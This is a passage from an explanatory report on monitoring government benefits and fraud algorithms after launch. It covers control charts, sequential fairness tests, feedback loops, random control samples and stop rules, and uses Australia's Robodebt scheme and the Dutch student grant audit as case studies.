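The next signal is the share of flags that caseworkers reject. A rising share suggests that the model's flags are becoming less accurate. A falling share is ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. A manager can tell these apart by occasionally mixing test files with known answers into the caseworkers' queue.

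### A control chart and a cumulative sum

Once reviews are complete, the agency can monitor its hit rate. Suppose the fictional agency has improved its model, so that 40% of its 500 monthly reviews now find an error or fraud. The rate will vary a little from month to month even if nothing is wrong. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, devised the control chart in the 1920s to separate such ordinary variation from real trouble in factories. The agency can set it up in three steps:

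1. Calculate the standard deviation, the usual size of the monthly variation: √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 500) = 2.2 percentage points.
2. Multiply it by three: 6.6 points.
3. Subtract the result from 40%, which gives a floor of 33.4%.

The agency investigates whenever the hit rate falls below the floor. If nothing is wrong, chance alone triggers an investigation about once in 55 years. But the chart is poor at detecting small, lasting changes. If the true hit rate drops to 36%, each monthly figure has about a 12% chance of falling below the floor, so the agency will take eight months on average to notice.

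The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls until they are large enough to notice. Each month the agency subtracts the hit rate from 40%, then subtracts another 0.02 to allow for ordinary variation. It adds the result to last month's total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It investigates when the total exceeds 0.088. A steady hit rate of 36% adds 0.02 a month, so the total would pass 0.088 in the fifth month. The table shows a hypothetical example with ordinary variation and a fault that begins in March.

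| Month | Hit rate | Below the 33.4% floor? | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 41% | No | 0 |
| February | 39% | No | 0 |
| March | 37% | No | 0.01 |
| April | 35% | No | 0.04 |
| May | 38% | No | 0.04 |
| June | 34% | No | 0.08 |
| July | 36% | No | 0.10 (alarm) |

With a lower threshold, the agency would notice a fall sooner but have more false alarms. While a fall from 40% to 36% goes unnoticed, the agency needlessly reviews an extra 20 people every month. The figures below are approximate averages.

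| Rule | Time to notice the fall | Extra people needlessly reviewed | One false alarm every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, floor of 33.4% | 8 months | 160 | 55 years |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 0.088 | 5 months | 100 | 640 years |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 0.05 | 3 months | 60 | 27 years |

The threshold of 0.088 looks far too cautious for an agency that watches only this number. An agency that watches 40 numbers, such as several rates for each of many groups, would get a false alarm about every eight months with the lower threshold and every 16 years with the higher one.

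Changes in small groups are still hard to detect. If only 50 of the monthly reviews concern claimants over 60, the floor of the control chart for this group is about 19%. Even if the group's hit rate halved to 20%, the agency would miss the drop in more than half of all months. It would have to combine several months of results or review more flags from the group.

### Checking often without crying wolf

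A fair system has a 5% chance of failing a single statistical test at the 5% significance level, provided the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. If an agency tests each month's new cases separately, a fair system has a 46% chance of failing at least once within a year. If it tests ten groups every month, it can expect six false alarms a year. Staff who investigate alarm after alarm and find nothing will soon stop taking them seriously.

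Sequential tests solve this problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues describe such a test as a series of bets. An imaginary sceptic starts with £1 and bets that the system flags people in group A more often than people in group B. The agency repeatedly compares one claimant from each group:

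- If the system flags only the claimant from group A, the sceptic's money grows by 30%.
- If it flags only the claimant from group B, her money shrinks by 30%.
- If it flags both or neither, nothing changes.

If the system flags both groups equally often, these bets are fair, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The agency can therefore check her money every day and treat £20 as an alarm. If the system flags 10% of group A and 5% of group B, she will typically reach £20 after about 340 pairs, which a large agency might process in a week or two. The example keeps the bet size fixed for simplicity, but Chugg and colleagues adjust it as results come in. Their method also works when an agency checks some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as it knows how likely each kind is to be checked. They tested it on credit, insurance and US census data, but not on a running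 benefits system.

A test for exact equality will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial difference, so a regulator may prefer to set a tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that continues until the evidence shows whether a system is within the tolerance, or until the auditor runs out of queries. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the test often ended without an answer. Comparing how often a system correctly flags people in each group took more data than comparing selection rates, since only cases with a real positive outcome count. Unlike Chugg and colleagues, Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact limit on false alarms.

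An agency therefore has to decide beforehand what it will do if a test is inconclusive. If the system keeps running until somebody proves it unfair, the people in the smallest groups have the least protection, because their data accumulate most slowly. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the open questions, and how to detect drift among the unsolved technical problems.

### What happens to claims nobody checks

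All the accuracy measurements so far depend on reviews, and caseworkers normally review only the claims that the system flags. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper on bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. A benefits agency likewise finds out whether a claim is wrong only if somebody checks it.

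The hit rate can therefore stay the same while the system gets worse. At the fictional agency, the model finds 200 of the 300 wrong claims each month and misses 100. Suppose fraudsters invent a method that the model doesn't recognise, and 200 more wrong claims a month get through. Reviews still find errors in 40% of the flagged claims, so neither the control chart nor the cumulative sum changes, although the model now misses three times as many errors.

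The problem grows if the agency trains its next model on the results. Two towns might have equally honest claimants, but for historical reasons staff make 60% of their checks in the first town, so about 60% of the errors they find come from there. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to the errors found, the first town gets 60% of them again. The unequal treatment continues year after year, and the records seem to justify it.

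Research on predictive policing made this feedback loop widely known. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to poor and largely Black neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When they assumed that extra patrols would uncover extra crime, its predictions became even more concentrated in the same places.

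In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism with a mathematical model, an urn with balls in two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, and if they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prevented this by giving less weight to crimes discovered where police already patrolled often.

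Neither of these two studies followed a police force that was using such a system, so they show what could happen under their assumptions. A randomised trial in Los Angeles by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between patrols directed by an algorithm and those directed by human analysts. This suggests the algorithm did not make things noticeably worse there. But the analysts may have chosen areas from the same skewed records, so the trial doesn't show that either method was fair.

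Benefits agencies meet the main condition for a feedback loop if they train a model on past investigations, as Amsterdam did, or keep adding new results to the training data, as the Dutch childcare benefits office did. The loop's strength depends on whether the agency has any information about people it would not normally investigate.

### The random control sample

An agency can get this information from a random control sample. Suppose the fictional agency randomly checks 200 of its 9,500 unflagged claims every month. While the model misses 100 errors a month, the checks will find about 6 errors in three months. If the new fraud method raises the number of missed errors to 300 a month, they will find about 19. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, so the agency would learn within a quarter that the model was missing more errors, which it could not learn from the hit rate.

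The random sample also helps to interpret a falling hit rate. If fraud declines by a tenth everywhere, the hit rate will fall from 40% to 36% and the cumulative sum will raise an alarm, even though the model is as good as ever. But errors in the random sample will decline too. DWP's control group allows this comparison. Norway's student loan fund, Lånekassen, also used a control group when it checked whether students lived away from their parents. According to the country's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a model chose 15,000 students to check in 2018, and the fund chose another 10,000 at random. Of the students the model chose, 11.6% failed the check, compared with 5.5% of those chosen at random. The US tax authority has also long audited some returns at random.

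The checks find few errors for the staff time they take. If each takes two hours, 200 checks a month use 400 hours, roughly the time of three caseworkers, and find about two errors. The same staff could find up to 80 errors by reviewing more claims like those the model flags. The roughly 25 errors the checks find each year are also too few to train a new model on, so the sample is mainly useful for measuring the existing one.

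An agency can reduce the cost by checking a larger share of claims with scores just below the cut-off, where missed errors are most likely, and of claims from small groups. It then has to correct for the uneven selection in its calculations. If the chance of a check is 1 in 10 for one kind of claim and 1 in 100 for another, each error found represents 10 claims of the first kind and 100 of the second. Every claim must have some chance of being checked, because the agency can't estimate the errors in a group it never checks.

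### Is it fair to check people without any suspicion?

About 198 of the 200 people in the fictional agency's monthly sample have done nothing wrong, and nothing in their claims gave reason to doubt them. A person may reasonably object that the state should have some grounds before it demands bank statements. DWP defends its model partly by arguing that targeted checks spare legitimate claimants the needless interventions that random checks cause.

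But a flag is often weak grounds for suspicion. At the fictional agency, 60% of flagged claims are correct, and some of the people who filed them were flagged only because they resemble others the agency investigated before. Being chosen by lottery doesn't imply that someone is dishonest, and a lottery exposes every group to the same risk of a check. It also protects flagged people, because without randomly chosen claims for comparison, they can't show that the model is no better than chance.

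Checking a small random sample is a light burden compared with checking everybody, which may be the alternative. Before DWP had the model and other data-driven controls, it required all Universal Credit claimants to attend an appointment in person before it paid an advance.

Random checks are easier to justify when they are less intrusive. A caseworker who compares a claim with records the agency already holds hardly disturbs anyone, but it would be hard to justify unannounced home visits at random just to measure a model. An agency can use a light check for the random sample, keep paying people while it checks them, and exclude anyone it has recently checked.

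Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a way to learn more without new checks. Some judges release more defendants than others, so a researcher can use the lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released the defendants they detained. Benefits agencies could compare caseworkers in the same way if each gets a similar mix of cases. The method can't be used to estimate results for claims that no caseworker would have checked, and a random sample helps most with those.

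### What an official standard requires

Australia has one of the more detailed official standards for monitoring. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires agencies to test a system periodically after launch and monitor its performance and drift against measures defined in advance. Agencies must make sure operators know when, why and how to intervene. They must also monitor how well staff and software work together and look for unintended consequences. The standard suggests, for example, checking whether some groups aren't using the system at all.

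The standard's provisions on alarms are weaker because they are only recommendations. Agencies should define severity levels for alerts, set a threshold for each level and decide whom to notify. They should also be able to return to the last stable version of a system, automatically after a predefined critical failure and by human decision otherwise. An agency could therefore meet every mandatory monitoring requirement without having an alarm threshold or an automatic stop. The standard also gives no numbers for acceptable drift or error rates. That is sensible for a document that covers everything from chatbots to fraud models, but it leaves each agency to make the hardest decision, which is how much drift or error to accept.

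The standard as a whole isn't binding. ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers, explains that the country's policy on the responsible use of AI in government strongly recommends that agencies adopt the standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* to the standard says it covers AI for administrative decisions but not "automated decision-making" or scripts whose work a human could repeat. This probably excludes software that only applies fixed rules, such as the income averaging behind Robodebt, though agencies may choose to apply the standard to it.

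DWP publishes more than most. It describes any ratio between groups outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. According to its public record, it retrains the advances model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The record doesn't include a threshold for a significant fall, or any result that would make DWP switch the model off.

### Setting a stop rule

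An alarm protects people only if somebody has to act on it. Most alarms have a harmless explanation, so not every alarm should stop the whole system. The fictional agency could set three levels of alarm, each with its own response.

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Any risk bin grows by a quarter | An analyst has five working days to find the cause |
| Partial stop | The cumulative sum for the hit rate passes 0.05 | Staff keep reviewing flags, but no flag delays a payment until the agency has explained the fall |
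| Full stop | More than 5% of claims arrive without income data | The software stops flagging automatically, and staff pick claims for review at random |

The full stop depends on the fastest signal because a computer can check for missing data without human judgement, and a broken data feed can affect thousands of people in a day. A person has to interpret the slower signals, but the partial stop protects claimants in the meantime. An agency also has to rehearse the full stop, or staff may find out during an emergency that nobody can process claims without the software.

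The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a needless pause does £20,000 of damage and a month with an undetected fault does £180,000, the agency should pause as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds 10% (20,000 ÷ 200,000). A control chart alone doesn't give this probability, which also depends on how common faults are. The calculation is still useful because the agency has to state how much harm it thinks a wrong flag does.

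How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a tool that looks for urgent messages from Universal Credit claimants, including those that suggest a risk of harm, among about two million messages a month. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, only 15.3% of the messages it flagged in 2024 were urgent, and it found 79.7% of the urgent ones. Staff therefore read between five and six ordinary messages for every urgent one. That is acceptable when a false alarm takes a minute to read and missing an urgent message could lead to a death. One could argue for an even lower threshold, since the tool still misses one urgent message in five. A fraud model with the same share of wrong flags would be intolerable if every flag stopped a payment.

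An agency can also make false alarms less harmful. Lånekassen now plans to use a model to choose which students get a reminder to report their address correctly. A student who gets one by mistake loses only the time it takes to read it.

The people who set alarm thresholds are rarely the ones harmed when a fault goes unnoticed. After a false alarm, managers have to explain the interruption, caseworkers have extra work, and taxpayers may lose money to fraud that the paused system would have caught. When a real fault is missed, claimants lose time or money, or worry about their claims, and the agency may never hear about it. Managers therefore have a reason to set thresholds too high, even if they mean well. An agency can counter this by including a claimants' representative when it sets thresholds, publishing a record of every time the system crosses one, and requiring a senior official to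 give written reasons for keeping a system running after an alarm.

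## Can complaints, appeals and staff warn in time?

A claimant who gets a demand for money she doesn't owe knows something is wrong the day the letter arrives. She also knows things the agency's statistics leave out, for example that her former employer has closed and can't supply payslips. Caseworkers, tribunal members and ombudsmen may notice that a rule breaks the law, a problem no control chart can detect. All of them can give early warning, but each sees only some of the cases.

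| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Letters nobody understands, demands sent to the wrong person | People who don't realise there is a mistake, or who fear trouble | Days or weeks |
| Caseworkers' overrides | Flags that don't fit the documents | Errors that the caseworker also makes, and cases no caseworker sees | Days or weeks |
| Staff warnings | The same fault in many files | Staff who expect managers to ignore or punish them | Weeks |
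| Appeals | Errors of law, decisions without enough evidence | People without the time, knowledge or confidence to appeal | Months |
| Ombudsman investigations | Patterns across cases, internal documents | Facts that the agency withholds | Months |

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 10% are wrong. If 2% of the people with a wrong decision appeal and 0.2% of those with a correct one do, a tribunal that never errs will hear 380 appeals and allow 200 of them, or 53%. If a fault then doubles the share of wrong decisions, the tribunal will allow 400 of 560 appeals, or 71%. A change in these figures is therefore more informative than their level.

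The agency also has to record why it lost each appeal. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, an Australian tribunal could set aside a welfare debt because the agency had miscalculated it, or waive a debt that was correct. Only the first outcome suggests a fault in the software.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period, often a whole year. The Royal Commission into the scheme describes this method in its overview, reprinted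 in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

In a simplified example of what could go wrong, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully declares no earnings while on benefit. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her A$26,000 in earnings comes to A$1,000 a fortnight.

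| | Using her actual earnings | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Penalty of 10% | A$0 | A$585 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$6,435 |

Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but almost nobody who had earnings while on benefit did, according to government data described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

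DHS had compared the same records for years, but staff used to check discrepancies before raising a debt. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, DHS planned 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace, so the expected savings depended on leaving out the staff checks.

### The warnings and what officials did with them

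In late 2014, before any claimant had received a letter, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior DHS official engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they prepared the submission.

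In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people DHS wrote to made contact, which was another warning. DHS could expect to average the earnings of most people, many of whom had moved or had left the benefit system years before. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the system had dealt with.

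DHS left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. This saved staff time but meant that fewer people could tell an employee that their debt was wrong. They told journalists instead, and in December 2016 and January 2017 the news carried many reports of wrong debts and the distress they caused. In the same period, the country's main welfare council wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced wrong debts.

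Staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of DHS in early 2017 about debts she could see were wrong, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, and a process requiring managers to review and answer staff feedback.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also opened an inquiry in early 2017. DSS gave the Ombudsman new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort, but held back the advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical problems but accepted the system as lawful. The investigation might have stopped the scheme,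 but ministers instead cited the report for years to defend it against critics.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

### Hundreds of tribunal decisions

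People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, reports that from 2016 to 2022 tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. Together, these are about one decision for every 700 people who eventually got refunds. To appeal, people had to understand how DHS had calculated the debt, which the notices didn't explain.

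In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaging could not prove a debt and was therefore unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It didn't attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, but the department didn't change its method or tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases.

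When DHS lost a case at the tribunal, it corrected that person's debt but kept averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a public one. In May 2018 an official advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the lack of appeals shielded DSS from bad publicity.

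In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permitted. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. The government changed its position only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the first applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government then settled the second case, and in November the court made a declaration to the same effect.

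The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers for the victims reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In its overview, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said officials should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017. The Australian Government has since agreed that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

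### What a rule about tribunal losses would have triggered

DHS could have adopted a rule in advance to suspend debts if any tribunal decision rejected the method behind them, rather than one person's calculation. The suspension would have lasted until an independent lawyer had given an opinion. Carney's decision would have triggered it in March 2017. The tribunal's successor must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks those rules would also have led to action no later than March 2017.

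| Rule | When it would have applied |
|---|---|
| Don't launch while the department's own lawyers doubt that the method is lawful | Late 2014 |
| Suspend the method after a tribunal finds it unlawful | March 2017 |
| Finalise draft legal advice within three months, or record why not | November 2018 |
| No rule (what happened) | November 2019 |

The Royal Commission has recommended the three-month limit on draft advice. It would have forced a decision ten months before the Solicitor-General's opinion.

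Suspending the method in March 2017 should have been easy, because DHS had already paused the online system in January to fix it and restarted it only after the Ombudsman's report. The Solicitor-General's opinion took about six months to obtain in 2019. At that pace, an opinion requested in March 2017 would have arrived that September, two years earlier. About 100,000 people already had averaged debts by then, so the rule would not have spared them the demands.

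A tribunal could hardly have acted much sooner on debts from the online system. One tribunal source at the time expected these debts to take at least six to eight months to reach it, which means March to May 2017 at the earliest, given the September 2016 launch. An agency that waited for 50 losses to be sure of a pattern would have taken months longer.

The main argument against acting on a single loss is that one mistaken tribunal member could halt a lawful scheme. But a suspension doesn't cancel anyone's debt, so if averaging had been lawful, DHS could have collected the money six months later. DHS also justified its course by pointing out that members disagreed, but disagreement about whether a method is lawful is a good reason to seek a binding ruling. The rule should count cases that the agency concedes too, or the agency could avoid a suspension by giving in to everyone who appeals.

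### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Appeals were slow because each person had to build a legal case. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose an easier process in which anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. The US vaccine safety database works this way. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This may help the customer but can leave the cause in place, as happened when DHS corrected one debt at a time.

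A statistical test can show whether one group is filing more than its share of reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all the system's users. One version of the test is sequential and relies on bets, like the fairness test with the imaginary sceptic.

Suppose casual workers make up 10% of an agency's claimants, and the agency wants an alarm if they file more than 15% of the reports. The sceptic starts with £1. Each report from a casual worker increases her money by 85%, and each report from anyone else reduces it by 15%. If casual workers file exactly 15% of the reports, these bets are fair. If they file 30%, she will typically reach £200 after about 75 reports. An agency that runs this test for ten groups, with an alarm at £200 for each, has at most a 5% chance of ever raising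 a false alarm. The fixed bet size is again a simplification.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on two datasets. The first contained real reports of heart inflammation after covid vaccination, in the order they arrived. For the second, they took mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. The table gives the results of the betting test.

| | Vaccine reports | Simulated mortgage reports |
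|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | 29, by age and sex | 115, by age, sex and race |
| Lower threshold for an alarm | 2 times the group's expected share | 1.2 times |
| Reports until the first alarm | 61 | 403 to 638 on average |
| Higher threshold for an alarm | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| Reports until the first alarm | 80 | 4,629 to about 16,400 on average |

With the lower threshold, the test would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, before doctors established that young men were most at risk. But the researchers already knew to look for heart inflammation, while an agency monitoring a new system wouldn't know which complaint mattered. The mortgage results are probably closer to what a benefits agency could expect, because the unequal treatment was less extreme and some simulated complaints came from people with weak finances.

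### When some groups complain more than others

The test measures who reports harm, which may differ from who suffers it. If a group is 25% more likely than average to report the same harm, the agency has to adjust for that. If the group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, it suffers at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

The agency rarely knows the reporting rates, so it has to assume a limit. In the mortgage simulations, Dai and colleagues also tried the unlikely case in which applicants with the weakest finances complained most. Alarms then came sooner, but the groups they identified tended to be less badly treated. One faster version of the test, at a threshold of 1.6, picked out groups whose average rate of harm was only 5% above normal. The betting test was slower, but the groups it picked out had an average rate 71% above normal.

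Underreporting is the bigger danger for a benefits agency. If a group suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report it, its share of the reports will look normal and raise no alarm. People who don't speak the language well, or who depend on the agency for next week's food, may be in this position. An agency could find out which groups underreport by phoning a random sample of claimants and asking whether they had a problem.

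The test also can't detect a fault that hurts every group equally, so the agency has to monitor the total number of reports as well. Someone must then be willing to act on the result. Dai and colleagues note that an organisation running its own reporting scheme can correct a fault quickly but may choose to ignore it. An outside group can publicise the fault but often struggles to find long-term funding.

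### Can a caseworker catch the errors?

Many governments rely on a human reviewer to catch mistakes before a claimant has to complain. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws and policy documents that call for such review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.

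People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often choose the wrong cases. American judges frequently detained defendants whose risk scores supported release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explaining the advice doesn't reliably help either, and in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice.

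Experiments published in 2025 also found that people often follow biased AI advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In an American experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job applicants. Without biased advice, they chose white and non-white applicants about equally often, but they followed severely biased recommendations in about 90% of cases.

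Neither experiment tested benefits staff, and the participants had only the information in front of them, whereas a caseworker can ask for a payslip. This matters because the old Australian reviews worked by obtaining facts that the computer didn't have. Even a caseworker who fully trusts the software can phone an employer and discover that a woman earned nothing in March. A caseworker who has two minutes to look at a score and the data behind it probably can't discover that.

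Some evidence also favours reviewers. Green cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Experiments have also found that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the advice. Green wants agencies to show that human review works before they adopt a system that depends on it, though he doesn't propose to abolish review. Ugale (2026) makes a similar case in *Bias in the Loop* for fraud detection in US federal agencies. He wants pilots and audits to examine how staff use risk scores as well as whether the scores are accurate.

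### Two offices with the same override rate

A low override rate is as ambiguous as a falling one. The table compares two imaginary offices that each review 1,000 flags and reject 2% of them. In Office A nearly all the flags are right, while in Office B the caseworkers miss most of the wrong ones. For simplicity, neither office rejects a correct flag.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 20 | 200 |
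| Wrong flags that caseworkers reject | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags that caseworkers accept | 0 | 180 |
| Expected rejections of 50 planted wrong flags | 50 | 5 |

Managers can tell the two offices apart by planting test cases with known answers. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If the caseworkers catch 5 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 10% of the real ones. The 20 real flags they rejected would then suggest about 200 wrong flags in total.

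This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 test cases. The true catch rate in Office B could be from about 3% to 22%, so the number of wrong flags could be between 90 and 600. Even 90 would justify an investigation. In Office A, the true catch rate could still be 94% even with a perfect result on 50 cases.

The planted files should include correct flags as well, or a caseworker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. European and British regulators have warned that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the law may treat its decisions as fully automated. But a minimum override rate is a bad target, because an agency could meet it by having staff reject flags at random.

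Test cases take time to write, and staff who recognise them will take more care with them than with real files. If managers use the results to punish individuals, caseworkers will look for the tests instead of the errors. It is safer to report results for a whole office and give staff more time per file when the catch rate is low. The tests also show only whether staff catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. A DHS manager who believed averaging was lawful would have planted files with the wrong employer or a duplicated wage, and marked a debt based on averaged income as correct.

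## How can an audit find discrimination in a running system?

An auditor can compare how a system treats different groups and find, for example, that most of its flags concern the same group of people. A caseworker who checks flags one at a time can't see this pattern. A common measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the selection rate of a group that may be at a disadvantage by that of a reference group, usually the one that does best. If an employment service offers training to 9% of female jobseekers and 12% of male ones, the ratio is 0.75.

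American hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Auditors also use this benchmark in Europe, although *Applied and Filtered* points out that EU law contains no such number. The guidelines assume that people want to be selected. Being flagged for investigation is a burden, so the equivalent warning sign is a ratio above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

The benchmark can mislead, partly because the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a system flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 2. If the auditor instead compares the shares not flagged, 98% and 99%, the ratio is 0.99 and the system passes easily. The ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance. This happens about 28% of the time with 50 people in each group and a true selection rate of 20% in both. Auditors therefore report a test of statistical significance alongside the ratio. The ratio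 also doesn't show what caused a gap between groups.

European courts consider the justification for a rule as well as its effect on different groups. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage. For example, because over 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 against a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers worse. A government can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An auditor's ratio is evidence of the disadvantage, but lawyers still have to judge whether the rule is justified.

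### The Dutch student grant checks

An auditor can't calculate the ratio without knowing who belongs to which group, and many agencies hold no data on ethnicity or origin. The Dutch education agency, DUO, had no such data. It pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to help staff choose whom to investigate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the complete scoring rules.

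To calculate the score, DUO gave students points for their age and distance from their parents' home, and sometimes added as many as 30 more depending on how long they had lived away. It then multiplied the total by a factor for their type of education. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. Suppose two 19-year-olds both live 7 km from their parents, which gives each of them 65 points. The one on a basic vocational course has a factor of 1.2 and scores 78, which is high risk. The one at university has a factor of 0.8 and scores 52, which is medium risk.

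The system's criteria did not include origin, but students with a non-European migration background (they or a parent were born outside Europe) more often took vocational courses and lived near their parents. The system gave more than 350,000 students a risk score, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years.

After others raised concerns, DUO asked the national statistics office for help. The office knew students' origins but supplied only the share of grant recipients with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. It rounded its counts to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten people. Auditors could match these figures to the scoring rules without learning any student's origin. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used this approach in its first audit in 2023. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination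 and announced €61 million in compensation.

### Searching for disadvantaged groups without data on origin

Not every agency can get such totals, so Holstege and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need them. They applied it to the 214,599 students from 2014 whose distance from their parents was known. It has six steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the students for a later test.
2. Put all the others in one cluster.
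3. Take the cluster in which the result (high risk or not) varies most, and split it into two clusters of students with similar education, age and distance.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough.
5. Repeat until no cluster can be split any further.
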